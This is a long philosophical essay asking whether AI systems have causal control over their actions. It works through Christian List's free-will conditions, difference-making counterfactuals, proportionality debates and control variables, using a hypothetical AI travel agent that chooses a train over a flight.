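# Do AI systems have causal control over their actions?

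## What would it mean for an AI system to control what it does?

An AI system has causal control over its actions if its own goals, beliefs and intentions make the difference to what it does. Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) counts such control among the conditions for free will. Whether any AI system has it is an open question, because there are two ways to explain what these systems do and it is not obvious how they are related. Every output comes from arithmetic on a chip, and an engineer could in principle write out each step without mentioning a goal. People who work with these systems also explain a system's behaviour by its goals and how it represents its situation. If the arithmetic already explains the output, it is unclear what the goals add to the explanation.

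Philosophers call the human version of this question the problem of mental causation. They ask how a thought can move an arm when the physics of brain and muscle already seems to account for the movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) explains that this matters because, if minds had no influence on behaviour, our bodies would move but we would never do anything. Much of the debate also applies to machines, but researchers can read and change the numbers inside a machine far more easily than the states of a brain.

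### How a language model books a train

Suppose an AI travel agent runs on a language model, a neural network trained to continue text. A customer in Munich writes that she has to be in Milan by Thursday evening. The agent finds a flight and a train at about the same price and books the train. It has made the same choice on other routes. The natural explanation is that the agent has the goal of keeping emissions low and believes that trains emit less than planes.

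The process behind the booking starts with text. Software joins the travel company's instructions, a description of the available tools, the customer's message and the search results into one long string. A tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through the network's layers one after another. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes what happens at each layer as a sum:

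$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that arrives at layer $\ell$ for a given position in the text. The attention term adds information from other positions, so the vector at the end of the string can reflect the emissions figures near the beginning. The feed-forward term adds the result of a further computation on the vector itself. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations, and they change with every input. Training fixed the weights, the numbers the layers use to compute each term, so they stay the same for every customer.

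After the last layer, the network uses one more set of weights to turn the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the agent has already produced most of a booking request and the next token has to name the means of transport. The model might give "train" a probability of 93 per cent and "flight" 6 per cent (the figures are made up). As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, the software then often picks the most probable token, but it can also sample. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the software for its Claude models samples by discarding the improbable tokens and drawing at random from the rest.

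After the chosen token is added to the text, the model computes the next one. Each token takes a complete pass through the network, as *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) describes, so even a short booking request takes dozens of passes. The choice of the train may be largely determined before the agent writes the token "train". If the agent has earlier written a sentence about emissions, that sentence is part of the input to every later pass and may have made choosing the train almost certain.

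The loop ends with a tool call. The model only emits a structured request, which Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes as an identifier, a tool name and the input for that tool. Other software reads the request, makes the purchase and puts the result back into the conversation.

### One booking at four levels

The same event allows at least four descriptions.

| Level | What the description mentions | The booking at that level |
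|---|---|---|
| Voltages | Electrical states of the chips | Billions of transistors switch on and off in a certain order |
| Arithmetic | Numbers and operations on them | A long run of multiplications and additions ends in a high probability for one token |
| Activations | The vectors at each layer and position | The last vector takes such-and-such values, layer by layer |
| Goals and beliefs | What the system aims at and how it represents its situation | The agent wants low emissions, believes the train emits less, and books it |

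Voltages, arithmetic and exact activation values are low-level states, which we describe in detail without saying what they mean. A goal or a belief is a high-level state, described by what it aims at or represents. Activations can cause confusion because researchers describe them at both levels. Saying that a pattern of activations represents a place or a date, for instance, is a coarser, high-level description of the same numbers.

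The coarse description is useful even when we have the detailed ones, because we can use it to state what different events have in common. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List gives the example of one taxi driver taking him to Victoria Station on Monday and another taking him to King's Cross on Tuesday. It would be extremely hard to state what the two rides have in common in terms of neurons and engine parts, but it is easy once we say that both drivers understood where he wanted to go and intended to take him there. The travel agent is similar. A booking from Munich to Milan and one from Paris to Lyon involve different text and therefore different activations, but in both cases the agent chose the option with lower emissions.

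The agent could not have had a different goal unless something in its activations, weights or input had also been different. Philosophers call this relation supervenience, meaning that there can be no high-level difference without some low-level difference. The low-level states, however, can vary while the goal stays the same. A low-level state that makes the goal present is called a realizer of that goal, and a high-level state with many possible realizers is called multiply realizable. The standard example is pain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, functionalists (who define mental states by their causes and effects) argued that a human and an octopus can both be in pain although their nervous systems have little in common.

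Computers provide less speculative examples. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, made by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and says it aims to give users answers of the same quality from each. If the travel agent ran on Claude, one booking might go through a Google chip and the next through an NVIDIA chip. The voltages would differ greatly, but nobody would say that the agent's goal had changed.

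Still, a change of realizer can sometimes change the action. Anthropic traced one fault on the Google chips to number formats. Some operations ran with 16-bit numbers and others with 32-bit numbers, which gave different results for which token was most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out of consideration. A travel agent with this fault could have had its goal fully in place and still booked the flight. Engineers have to make sure that the action stays the same when the realizer changes, and they can fail.

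Different chips carry out nearly the same arithmetic when they run the same model, so any goals that come with that arithmetic are preserved. It is harder to show that two quite different patterns of activations realize the same goal, because that requires an independent way to identify the goal.

### List's three conditions

List takes three conditions to be jointly necessary and sufficient for free will. The first is intentional agency, which requires that the entity act in a goal-directed way on the basis of intentional states, meaning states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires. The second is alternative possibilities, meaning that the entity could take different courses of action. The third is causal control, which requires that "the entity's intentional states are the difference-making causes of those actions". List argues that these conditions match distinctions courts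 already make. A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets them, but a sleepwalker who knocks over a vase does not.

A state is a difference-making cause of an action, roughly, if across relevantly similar situations the state leads to the action and the action doesn't happen without it. So the travel agent has causal control over its booking if it would not have booked the train without the goal of low emissions, and if, with that goal, it would also book the train on similar trips.

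This requires more than the goal or belief being present somewhere in the system. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined agents whose activations contained recoverable information about their surroundings, and found that poor choices did not simply come from missing or wrong information. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway. These cases illustrate the problem but don't show how often it happens. Similarly, an AI travel agent could represent the emissions of every connection correctly and still book by price.

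Causal control also requires the first condition, since a system with no intentional states has none that could cause anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that a wide range of philosophical accounts of belief and desire allow language-model agents to have them. They note that psychofunctionalists, who look at how a mind works inside, may disagree because these systems work so differently from human beings. List's more practical test is whether we can explain a system clearly better as an agent than in any other way. Passing this test is evidence, though not proof, that the system is an agent. A thermostat fails because a mechanical explanation of it is just as good and simpler.

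List does not claim that any current system meets all three conditions. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that the Finnish philosopher Frank Martela studied two agents that ran on large language models and concluded that generative AI meets all three. How much weight his conclusion deserves depends mostly on what one accepts as evidence for the third condition.

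### Which entity would have the control?

On List's view, control, like free will, is a property of the whole AI system that the computer implements, not of the computer as a physical device. So we do not have to say that a server in a data centre wanted to keep emissions low, which would sound odd. Similarly, we say that a person, rather than their brain, chose the train, although the brain is part of the hardware that makes the choice possible.

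The technical details support him. Anthropic splits its models across tens of chips or more, so there is often no single device to point to. The weights alone are also a poor candidate, because a file of numbers on a disk can't book anything. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes tools that run on the company's own servers from tools that run in the application of whoever built the agent, so the purchase itself may happen somewhere other than where the model runs. "The travel agent" therefore has to mean the model processing a particular text, together with the software that runs the loop and executes the calls.

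This leaves open how many agents there are when two customers write at the same time. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers also rejects the hardware as the agent, and he rejects the abstract model too. He argues that we talk to virtual entities that belong to particular threads of conversation, and he credits them with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". The difference from List's broader "system" matters when a goal comes from the conversation. If one customer asks for low emissions and the other does not, Chalmers can say that one agent has the goal and the other doesn't, whereas someone who treats the whole service as one agent has to say that its goals vary from customer to customer.

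A different proposal includes human beings in the unit. List discusses Sven Nyholm's view that machines such as self-driving cars act only within collaborations that people initiate, supervise and manage. The travel agent, too, does nothing until a customer writes. List replies that his own claim concerns the phases in which a system is making choices, and that between those phases it may be dormant, like a hibernating animal. That seems right about causal control, because who started an activity is a separate question from what made the difference between the train and the flight.

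### Two worries that are easy to confuse

People who doubt that the agent controls its booking often say that it is "just an algorithm". This can express either of two objections.

One argument is about exclusion. The activations and the arithmetic on them were enough to produce the tool call, so if the goal is anything more than what realizes it, it seems to have played no part in causing the call. The other argument is about determinism. Given the weights, the text and the rule for picking tokens, only one booking was possible, so the agent never had a choice between the train and the flight.

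The worries about determinism and exclusion are separate, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose a truly random physical process picks each token from the model's probabilities. The agent's action is then no longer determined, since it might have booked the flight. The exclusion worry is just as strong as before, because the activations and the random draw together still produced the booking, and that explanation doesn't mention a goal. Conversely, someone could be convinced that the goal caused the booking and still object that the agent, with that goal and that input, could not have done anything else.

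Everyday unpredictability does not settle either worry. The AI company Thinking Machines points out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that language-model services give varying outputs even when the software always picks the most probable token, which in theory should make them deterministic. This variation comes from how the computation runs and gives the agent's goal no additional influence.

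List also separates the two objections, matching each to a condition on his checklist. Determinism threatens alternative possibilities, while exclusion threatens causal control. He adds a more radical challenge, which holds that goals and beliefs do not exist, since they do not appear in fundamental physics. He replies that unemployment does not appear in quantum mechanics either, and nobody concludes that it is unreal.

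### Consciousness and responsibility

Causal control does not by definition require consciousness. Consciousness concerns what it is like to be a subject, while control concerns which states make a difference to behaviour, which others can investigate from the outside. List holds that a system could in principle have either without the other. Some philosophers disagree because they think only conscious beings can have the beliefs or goals that the first condition for control requires.

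*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* criticises List on different grounds, using studies in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they presumed that the robots were conscious. This is a problem for anyone trying to capture the ordinary meaning of "free will". It has less force against causal control, because such studies record when people will use a term. We can investigate whether the goal of low emissions made the difference to a booking by changing the goal and seeing what the agent books.

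Moral responsibility requires control, since it makes little sense to hold someone responsible for behaviour that their own deliberations and decisions did not cause, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. List argues that responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thinking, and finds it plausible that great apes have agency, choice and control although non-human animals largely lack the capacity for moral thinking. If the travel agent strands its customer in Verona, a lack of control over the booking would be a reason not to blame it. Even if it had control, it would remain open whether the blame belongs with the agent or with the company that deployed it.

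## When does a goal or belief make a difference to an action?

List's idea of a difference-making cause comes from earlier work with the philosopher Peter Menzies. List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, take it that changing a cause should change its effect. Suppose F is a possible cause, such as the travel agent's goal of low emissions, and G is a possible effect, such as booking the train. F makes a difference to G if it meets two conditions:

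1. Presence condition: in every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present.
2. Absence condition: in every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent.

Something can meet the presence condition without making a difference. A man who takes a contraceptive pill won't get pregnant, but he wouldn't have got pregnant without it either. Similarly, on a route with no flights, the travel agent would book the train whatever its goal was, so the goal makes no difference. A state can also meet only the absence condition. If the agent had not believed that the customer needed to get to Milan, it would not have booked a train. But it could have had that belief and booked a flight, so the belief doesn't explain why it chose the train.

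Whether a goal or belief makes a difference to an action depends largely on which situations we treat as relevantly similar. For the travel agent, these might be trips where the same model has the same tools and finds a train and a flight at about the same price. A trip from Munich to New York would not count, because the customer can't get there by train, whatever the agent's goal.

### The closest possible situations

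List and Menzies also write the two conditions as counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if something were the case:

$$F \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} G \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg F \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg G$$

In words, if F were present, G would be present, and if F were absent, G would be absent. They adapt the philosopher David Lewis's theory of when such statements are true. Lewis ranks possible situations (he calls them worlds) by how similar they are to the actual one. We can picture the ranking as nested spheres around the actual situation, where anything inside a sphere is more similar to the actual situation than anything outside it. To test "if P were true, Q would be true", we take the smallest sphere that contains a situation where P is true. The statement holds if Q is true in every situation in that sphere where P is true.

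We also have to avoid reasoning backwards from effects to causes, which List and Menzies rule out. Suppose the agent's low-emissions goal leads it both to book the train and to add a line about carbon savings to its confirmation email. When we imagine the line missing, we leave the goal and the booking as they were. Otherwise we could argue that without the line there would have been no goal, and therefore no train, which would make the line a cause of the booking.

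List and Menzies disagree with Lewis about what the innermost sphere contains. For Lewis, it contains only the actual situation, because nothing else is as similar to the actual situation as itself. But then the presence condition is met automatically whenever F and G both occur. The agent had its goal and booked the train, so it booked the train in the closest situation where it had the goal, which is the actual one. The customer's having a six-letter surname would meet the condition in the same way. List and Menzies therefore let the innermost sphere contain other situations that count as equally close. The agent must now book the train in all of those where it has the goal, as well as in the actual one.

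One of Lewis's own examples gives a reason to want this stronger condition. He writes a letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. The candidate who would otherwise have got it takes a job in another city, where she marries and has descendants. Without the letter, those descendants would never have been born, and so would never have died. Yet we hesitate to say that the letter caused their deaths. Woodward, whose discussion List and Menzies follow, explains this reluctance by how easily the chain could have broken. If the candidate had left a party a little earlier, she might never have met her husband. We expect a cause to produce its effect even if circumstances are somewhat different.

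Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, objects that ordinary counterfactuals don't work this way. Anna bets Beth that if Anna flicked a switch, the light would come on. Anna flicks it and the light comes on. Beth has to pay, even though the bulb was loose and the light might easily have stayed off.

His other complaint is that the results depend heavily on the size of the innermost sphere, which the account does not specify. Suppose you wave for a taxi. If the sphere is small, your intention to wave for a taxi and your more general intention to wave both meet the conditions. If it is large enough to include situations in which you wave to a friend instead, only the intention to wave for a taxi meets them. If it is larger still, and also includes situations in which a sudden weakness stops you from waving, neither intention meets them.

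The bet seems the less serious problem to me, because we can state the presence condition in terms of relevantly similar situations without claiming that this is what "if" means in conversation. But the size of the sphere matters however we state the condition. People who test an AI system can at least write down beforehand which prompts, tools and routes they will treat as similar, so that others can check whether the result holds under a different choice.

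### How much detail belongs in the cause?

The best-known example is the philosopher Stephen Yablo's pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. Someone shows her a crimson target and she pecks. Did the red or the crimson cause the peck?

Red meets both conditions, since Sophie pecks at red targets and ignores the rest. Crimson meets the presence condition, because every crimson target is red. But it fails the absence condition, because if the target had not been crimson, it might have been scarlet, and Sophie would still have pecked. "Coloured" is too general and fails the presence condition, since she doesn't peck at blue targets. The right description depends on what the pigeon has learned. If Sophie had learned to peck only at crimson targets, crimson would meet both conditions and red would fail the presence condition.

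List and Menzies make the same point with a drug example. A patient can receive 0, 50, 100, 150 or 200 mg, and recovers only on a dose of 150 mg or more. One patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "A dose above 50 mg" is too vague to be the cause, because patients on 100 mg don't recover. "A dose of exactly 150 mg" is too specific, because patients on 200 mg recover too. "A dose of at least 150 mg" meets both conditions.

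List and Menzies take their main example of an intention from neuroscience, and they credit its use in this debate to Woodward's *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (2008). Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded individual neurons in monkeys' parietal reach region, an area that encodes plans to reach for a particular target. They wanted to build prosthetic devices that paralysed people could control by intending to reach for something. Their program linked patterns in the recorded firing to the monkeys' reaches. List and Menzies report that it predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5 per cent accuracy, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected from random guessing if the targets were equally likely.

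The recordings of intentions were averages of how often neurons fired. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average, so different sequences can realize the same intention. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit and does so. List and Menzies argue that if its neurons had not fired in that exact sequence, they would have fired in another sequence that realized the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached for the fruit. The exact sequence therefore fails the absence condition, while the intention meets both conditions.

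The 67.5 per cent figure supports only part of this argument. It shows that a fairly coarse signal carries a good deal of information about where the monkey will reach, but not what would have happened if a different sequence had realized the same intention. List and Menzies acknowledge that they are assuming another realizer would have taken the first one's place. The assumption is plausible for monkeys, but we would need to check it for an AI system.

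### Eight ways the travel agent could have been

Suppose the travel agent's activations could take only eight patterns on trips like the one to Milan. Four, g1 to g4, realize the low-emissions goal, and the other four, h1 to h4, don't. On the actual trip, the pattern was g1. The patterns and the bookings are invented.

| | g1 (actual) | g2 | g3 | g4 | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
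| Low-emissions goal? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Booking | train | train | train | train | flight | flight | flight | flight |

If we treat all eight patterns as equally close, the goal meets both conditions, because the agent books the train in all four cases with the goal and the flight in all four without it. Pattern g1 meets only the presence condition. The agent books the train whenever g1 occurs, but if g1 had been absent, the pattern might have been g2, g3 or g4, and the agent would still have booked the train. The goal therefore made the difference to the booking, even though g1 was enough to produce it.

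This result changes if the patterns are not equally close. In Jäger's version of the pigeon case, a box contains one crimson disk and one blue disk. Scientists randomly draw the crimson one, and Sophie pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, so Sophie would not have pecked. Crimson therefore meets the absence condition, although the exact shade still seems irrelevant.

Something similar could easily happen with software. Suppose the travel company's instructions contain one sentence about emissions, which an employee can switch on or off. Everything else stays fixed, and the same input always gives the same result. The pattern is g1 when the sentence is on and h1 when it is off. Here g1 makes as much difference as the goal does, because g2, g3 and g4 would never have occurred.

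Jäger's remedy is to ask, more specifically, whether the agent would still book the train if we removed g1 but kept the goal. It would, under g2, g3 or g4, so the booking didn't require g1 in particular. In general, he counts an event as required for an effect only if the effect would not occur without that event, even when the broader events it guarantees still occur.

The remedy fails if we allow artificial combinations of unrelated properties, so Jäger excludes them. Suppose Sophie also pecks at anything with a worm attached. Every red target is also "red or with a worm attached". If we remove the red but keep that combined property, the target must have a worm, so Sophie still pecks. We would then have to conclude that red wasn't required. Jäger thinks mental states such as pain are not artificial in this way, even if many different brain states can realize them.

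We can't take this for granted with the four g patterns. If all they have in common is that they lead to the train, then "the low-emissions goal" is just a name for whatever makes the agent book the train. The goal would then meet both conditions without explaining anything. Saying that the patterns realize this goal is more informative if they also lead the agent to recommend a coach over a hire car, or to warn a customer about a connecting flight. We then have some reason, apart from the booking, to say that they realize a goal of keeping emissions low.

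### Bookings that vary from run to run

List and Menzies restrict their account to deterministic causes, though they say extending it to probabilities is straightforward. The account needs that extension to cover a language model that samples its tokens. Suppose the travel agent books the train in 95 per cent of runs with the low-emissions goal and in 10 per cent of runs without it (again, the figures are invented). The goal strictly fails both conditions, because the agent sometimes books the flight with the goal and sometimes books the train without it, but it would be strange to conclude that the goal makes no difference.

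A natural replacement is to require that the action be more probable with the goal than without it when everything else relevant is the same. Here the difference is

$$0.95 - 0.10 = 0.85.$$

We should get these figures by giving the agent the goal in some runs and removing it in others. Sorting past bookings instead could mislead us, because customers who mention emissions may also be more likely to ask for a train outright, and that request could account for much of the difference.

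The same calculation for g1 depends on what would take its place. Suppose every g pattern leads to the train 95 per cent of the time and every h pattern 10 per cent of the time. If another g pattern would replace g1 in nine cases out of ten, the probability of the train without g1 is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.865.$$

Pattern g1 therefore raises the probability by only 0.085, a tenth as much as the goal does. But if an h pattern would always replace g1, as with the on/off sentence, g1 raises the probability by 0.85, as much as the goal does. Jäger's problem remains when we use probabilities, and we would again have to compare g1 with other patterns that realize the same goal.

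The g patterns may also differ slightly in their effects. Suppose they lead the agent to book the train in 99, 97, 94 and 90 per cent of runs. If all four are equally common, the average is still 95 per cent, but someone who knows the exact pattern can predict the booking a little better than someone who knows only the goal. David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo, in The Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, compare this kind of loss to lossy compression, in which we accept a coarser description although it carries less information about the effect. They also point out that Woodward says far less about such cases than about deterministic ones. For the travel agent the loss is small, because the exact pattern changes the probability by at most nine percentage points, while the goal changes it by 85. These figures don't settle how strong an influence has to be before we call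 it control.

### Must a cause be proportional to its effect?

Yablo calls a cause proportional to its effect if it contains neither too much detail nor too little. Under List and Menzies's conditions, a causal claim is true only if the cause is proportional. Several philosophers think this requirement is a mistake.

Shapiro and Sober, in *Against Proportionality* (2012), criticise proportionality, the requirement that a statement of the form "C caused E" should mention no more than was necessary to bring about E. In their counterexample, a quantity Y depends on another quantity X, and Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. Suppose X is in fact 3. Y would also have been 6 if X had been 22, so X's being 3 was not necessary for Y's being 6. A strict proportionality requirement would therefore make "X = 3 caused Y = 6" false, which is hard to believe.

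They also argue that causal claims are contrastive, meaning that we compare the cause with some alternative to it. In the drug example, taking 150 mg rather than 100 mg made the difference to the patient's recovery, but taking 150 mg rather than 200 mg did not. Similarly, we could say that the travel agent's having g1 rather than h1 made a difference to the booking, but having g1 rather than g2 did not. List and Menzies accept that causal claims involve contrasts, but when a property is either present or absent, they compare its presence with its absence. In the eight-pattern example, the absence of g1 covers both g2 and h1, which is why g1 doesn't count as making the difference.

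McDonnell, in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, argues that the requirement would make many everyday claims false. We say that drinking hemlock caused Socrates's death, although another poison would also have killed him. We say that a dog's bark woke the baby, although a slammed door would also have done it. List and Menzies could reply that no other poison would have been available if Socrates had not drunk the hemlock. McDonnell answers that Yablo's story also leaves open whether another red target was available, and List and Menzies assume that one was.

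He also raises the case of a backup cause. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window. If she hadn't thrown it, Billy would have, and he never misses. Suzy's throw broke the window, but the window would have broken without it, so the throw fails the absence condition. List and Menzies set such cases aside to keep their account simple.

AI systems can easily have backups. Suppose the travel company's software changes any flight booking to a train whenever the rail journey takes less than eight hours. On such a route, the agent asks for the train because of its low-emissions goal, so the software has nothing to change. Without the goal, the agent would have asked for a flight, and the customer would have received a train ticket anyway. The goal made a difference to what the agent asked for but not to which ticket the customer received. An evaluator who looked only at the tickets would wrongly conclude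 that the goal had no effect. Woodward handles such cases by keeping the backup inactive, as it actually was, and asking what would have happened without the cause. Here the customer would have received a plane ticket, so the goal is a cause of the train ticket as well.

Woodward agrees with Shapiro and Sober that "X = 3 caused Y = 6" can be true, but he still defends proportionality. In The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), he distinguishes causal claims that are false from those that leave something out. The claim that Sophie pecked because the target was coloured is false, since it implies that she would peck at a blue one. The claim that she pecked because the target was scarlet leaves out that she would have pecked at other shades of red. Claims can leave out more or less, so Woodward thinks the more proportional claim is normally better, though the less proportional one can still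 be true.

Woodward therefore disagrees with List and Menzies about g1. McDonnell quotes a footnote in which he writes, "I do not regard proportionality as a necessary condition for causation". Woodward's chapter on Menzies's work, *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, traces their differences partly to assumptions about counterfactuals. McDonnell explains that when List and Menzies imagine one realizer absent, they usually let another take its place, whereas in 2008 Woodward saw no reason to do so unless some specific mechanism would supply the replacement. He later revised his rules for variables that are logically connected. If nothing replaces g1, the goal disappears with it and the agent books the flight, so g1, like the goal, counts as a cause of the train booking.

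People's intuitions don't yet settle the matter. Woodward describes experiments by Lien and Cheng (2000) in which considerations much like proportionality strongly influenced causal judgments. But he knows of no study that asked people whether the red or the scarlet caused the pigeon to peck. Maslen adds that the appeal of Yablo's examples may have pragmatic explanations, such as how loosely we name causes. We might prefer "red" because it is more helpful to say, without thinking that "scarlet" is false.

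The opposite worry is that proportionality favours descriptions that are too general. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that the requirement leads either to explanations at too low a level or to ones so high-level that they are almost empty. "The agent was in some state that leads to booking trains" would be an almost empty explanation. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that moderately abstract explanations are best at identifying the changes that would have altered the outcome. This gives us a reason to explain the booking by the agent's goal. If we know that the agent booked the train because it wanted low emissions, we know that removing the sentence about emissions from its instructions might lead it to book a flight instead. We couldn't work that out from knowing only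 that it was in a train-booking state.

I think Woodward is more convincing about everyday causal claims, since it is very hard to deny that the hemlock killed Socrates. His view still allows the travel agent's goal to be a difference-making cause of its booking, but he disagrees with List and Menzies about whether g1 was also a cause. List now asks whether an AI system's goals and representations sometimes explain its actions better than its low-level states do, which is close to how Woodward uses proportionality. McDonnell warns that if we use proportionality in this weaker way, only to judge which explanation is better, we can't use it to show that g1 was not a cause, and it won't persuade someone who thinks g1 was the only cause.

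## What is a control variable, and does having one amount to having control?

List also describes causal control in terms of control variables. He takes the definition from a 2012 paper by the philosopher Adina Roskies, which defines them as "parameters which, when changed, lead to systematic changes in other variables of interest". The position of a radio's volume knob is a control variable for loudness, because turning the knob changes the loudness in a regular way. An AI system would have causal control if changes in its goals and beliefs led to systematic changes in its actions.

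The philosopher John Campbell had already applied the idea to human minds. List quotes three claims that Campbell made in 2010 about how we explain what people do:

1. Psychological variables, such as how much someone wants something, are control variables for their actions.
2. These variables supervene on physical ones, so they can't change unless something physical changes too.
3. At the physical level, there are no control variables for those actions.

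The third claim is consistent with the fact that a change in someone's brain can change what they do. A physical change can alter an action even if there is no physical variable that we could turn up and down to get the action we want.

A blog post called *campbell's causal control criteria* reports on a talk in Oxford in which Campbell discussed how to recognise a control variable. Its author says he doesn't recall every criterion, but he names four. Applied to the radio, they come to roughly this:

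- **Total mapping:** every position of the knob corresponds to some loudness.
- **Dose response:** turning the knob further has a larger effect.
- **No gratuitous redundancy:** the knob doesn't have millions of settings that all sound the same.
- **Ready computability:** it is easy to work out which setting will produce the loudness we want.

Like the knob, the exact state of every electron in the radio determines the loudness, so it meets the first criterion. But a vast number of electron states produce the same loudness, they don't run in any useful order from less to more, and nobody could work out which one to choose.

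### Turning the travel agent's goal up and down

Suppose we can set the strength of the travel agent's low-emissions goal to 0, 1, 2 or 3. We run the agent many times at each setting, on trips where the train and the flight cost about the same. The figures are invented.

| Strength of the goal | Runs in which the agent books the train |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 95% |

Comparing only the top and bottom settings gives a difference of 85 percentage points, the same as in the earlier example where the goal was either present or absent. The two middle settings add information. If the results had been 10, 80, 30 and 95 per cent, the difference would still be 85 points, but turning the goal up from 1 to 2 would make the agent book fewer trains, so the goal would make a difference without being a good control variable. With the results in the table, someone who wants the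 agent to take the train on about two thirds of trips knows to choose setting 2.

The effect doesn't have to be equally large at each step. In percentage points, the steps in the table are 25, 35 and 25, so the middle one is the largest. In terms of odds (the probability of the train divided by the probability of the flight), the last step is the largest:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \approx 0.11, \qquad \frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 0.54, \qquad \frac{0.70}{0.30} \approx 2.33, \qquad \frac{0.95}{0.05} = 19.$$

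The odds grow by a factor of about 4.8, then 4.3, then 8.1. Which step has the largest effect therefore depends on how we measure it, but on either measure a stronger goal means more trains.

### Are there control variables at the lower level too?

A medical case casts some doubt on Campbell's third claim. *Agency and intervention* (Roskies, 2015) discusses deep brain stimulation, a treatment in which an implanted electrode sends electrical pulses into the brain. Doctors can change the strength and frequency of the pulses from outside. One patient with Tourette's syndrome crouched in a corner, spoke in a childish voice and kicked at anyone who approached when doctors increased the strength, because he feared being thrown into the basement. When they reduced it, he responded normally again.

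The strength of the pulses is a physical variable that clearly affected what he did, but it is a poor control variable for most human action. Doctors find the right settings by trial and error, and Roskies says that scientists don't really understand how the treatment works. Nobody knows of a setting that would make a patient vote for a particular party. List says only that giving people information and motives is usually more effective than trying to influence their brains directly.

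His question about AI is also more modest than Campbell's third claim. He asks whether the control variables for a system's actions are always at a low, algorithmic level, or at least sometimes at a higher level, where we describe what the system represents and aims at. He only needs them to be at the higher level sometimes. If a fault in a chip's number format changed one of the travel agent's bookings, the agent's goal could still be the control variable for the rest.

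The two levels are harder to separate in a language model than in a brain. Researchers can steer a model by adding a chosen pattern to its activations, scaled by a number that sets the pattern's strength. That number is part of the arithmetic, but it could meet all four of Campbell's criteria. List could reply that researchers choose the pattern because of what it represents, and that without knowing this they would have little reason to try it over countless others. This seems right, but it isn't enough to support Campbell's third claim for AI, because someone given the pattern without knowing what it represents could still use it to steer the model.

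### The radio doesn't control its loudness

The volume knob is a control variable for the radio's loudness, but the person turning the knob, not the radio, controls the loudness. Whoever can set a control variable can control the outcome, but calling something a control variable doesn't specify who can set it.

The same is true of variables that affect people. Campbell, in *Is Psychology Ineliminable from Psychiatry, in Finding the Causal Structure of Disorders?*, uses the phrase "control panels" for psychiatric disorders and lists factors that researchers have proposed as causes of alcohol dependence, including inherited risk and childhood sexual abuse. Even if one of these were a control variable for how much someone drinks, that would not mean they control their drinking, since they chose neither their genes nor their childhood.

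List can answer these examples because, on his definition, only a system's own intentional states count towards causal control. A radio has no intentional states, and an inherited risk is not an intentional state.

Another of Roskies's cases is harder for List. A 60-year-old man, "Mr. B", received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had always had wide musical tastes, but under stimulation he wanted to listen only to Johnny Cash. The preference disappeared whenever the stimulators stopped working. While it lasted, Mr. B's desire was an intentional state of his own, and it presumably made the difference to what he played. He therefore had causal control over his choice of music by List's definition. But he seems to have had less control than before, because an electric current had determined what he wanted.

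The travel agent could be in a similar position. Suppose an employee of the travel company sets the strength of the agent's goal for each customer. The goal still makes the difference to the booking, but so does the employee, who can choose whether the agent books a train or a flight. What would the agent need in order to have control itself, and not merely pass on the employee's?

### Feedback and reasons

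Plausibly, a system that controls a variable must set it itself, but the system also has to be able to change what it does because of reasons, which are considerations that count for or against an action. Some radios have a circuit that measures the incoming signal and turns up the amplification when the signal fades, to keep the volume steady. A thermostat does the same for temperature. Both devices have control in an engineer's sense, but neither passes List's test for being an agent, so feedback is not enough.

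People can do this even with their own states of mind. Kendler and Woodward (2021), in *Top-Down Causation in Psychiatric Disorders*, describe patients whose religious beliefs or close relationships seem to have changed the course of their illness. We can't directly alter the biology behind a psychiatric disorder, but Kendler and Woodward argue that we can change some of our psychological states, which work like a radio's tuning dial and set off physical processes we usually know nothing about. They add that this is possible only if our mental capacities are partly independent of one another. If a craving for alcohol also took over a person's judgement about whether to drink, the person would have nothing left to resist it with.

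For the travel agent, this means that something other than the low-emissions goal must be able to weaken or outweigh it. Suppose the customer writes that she is travelling to Milan for an operation and can't risk a delay. An agent with this kind of independence could book the flight in response. If later search results showed that the airport was closed, it could switch back to the train.

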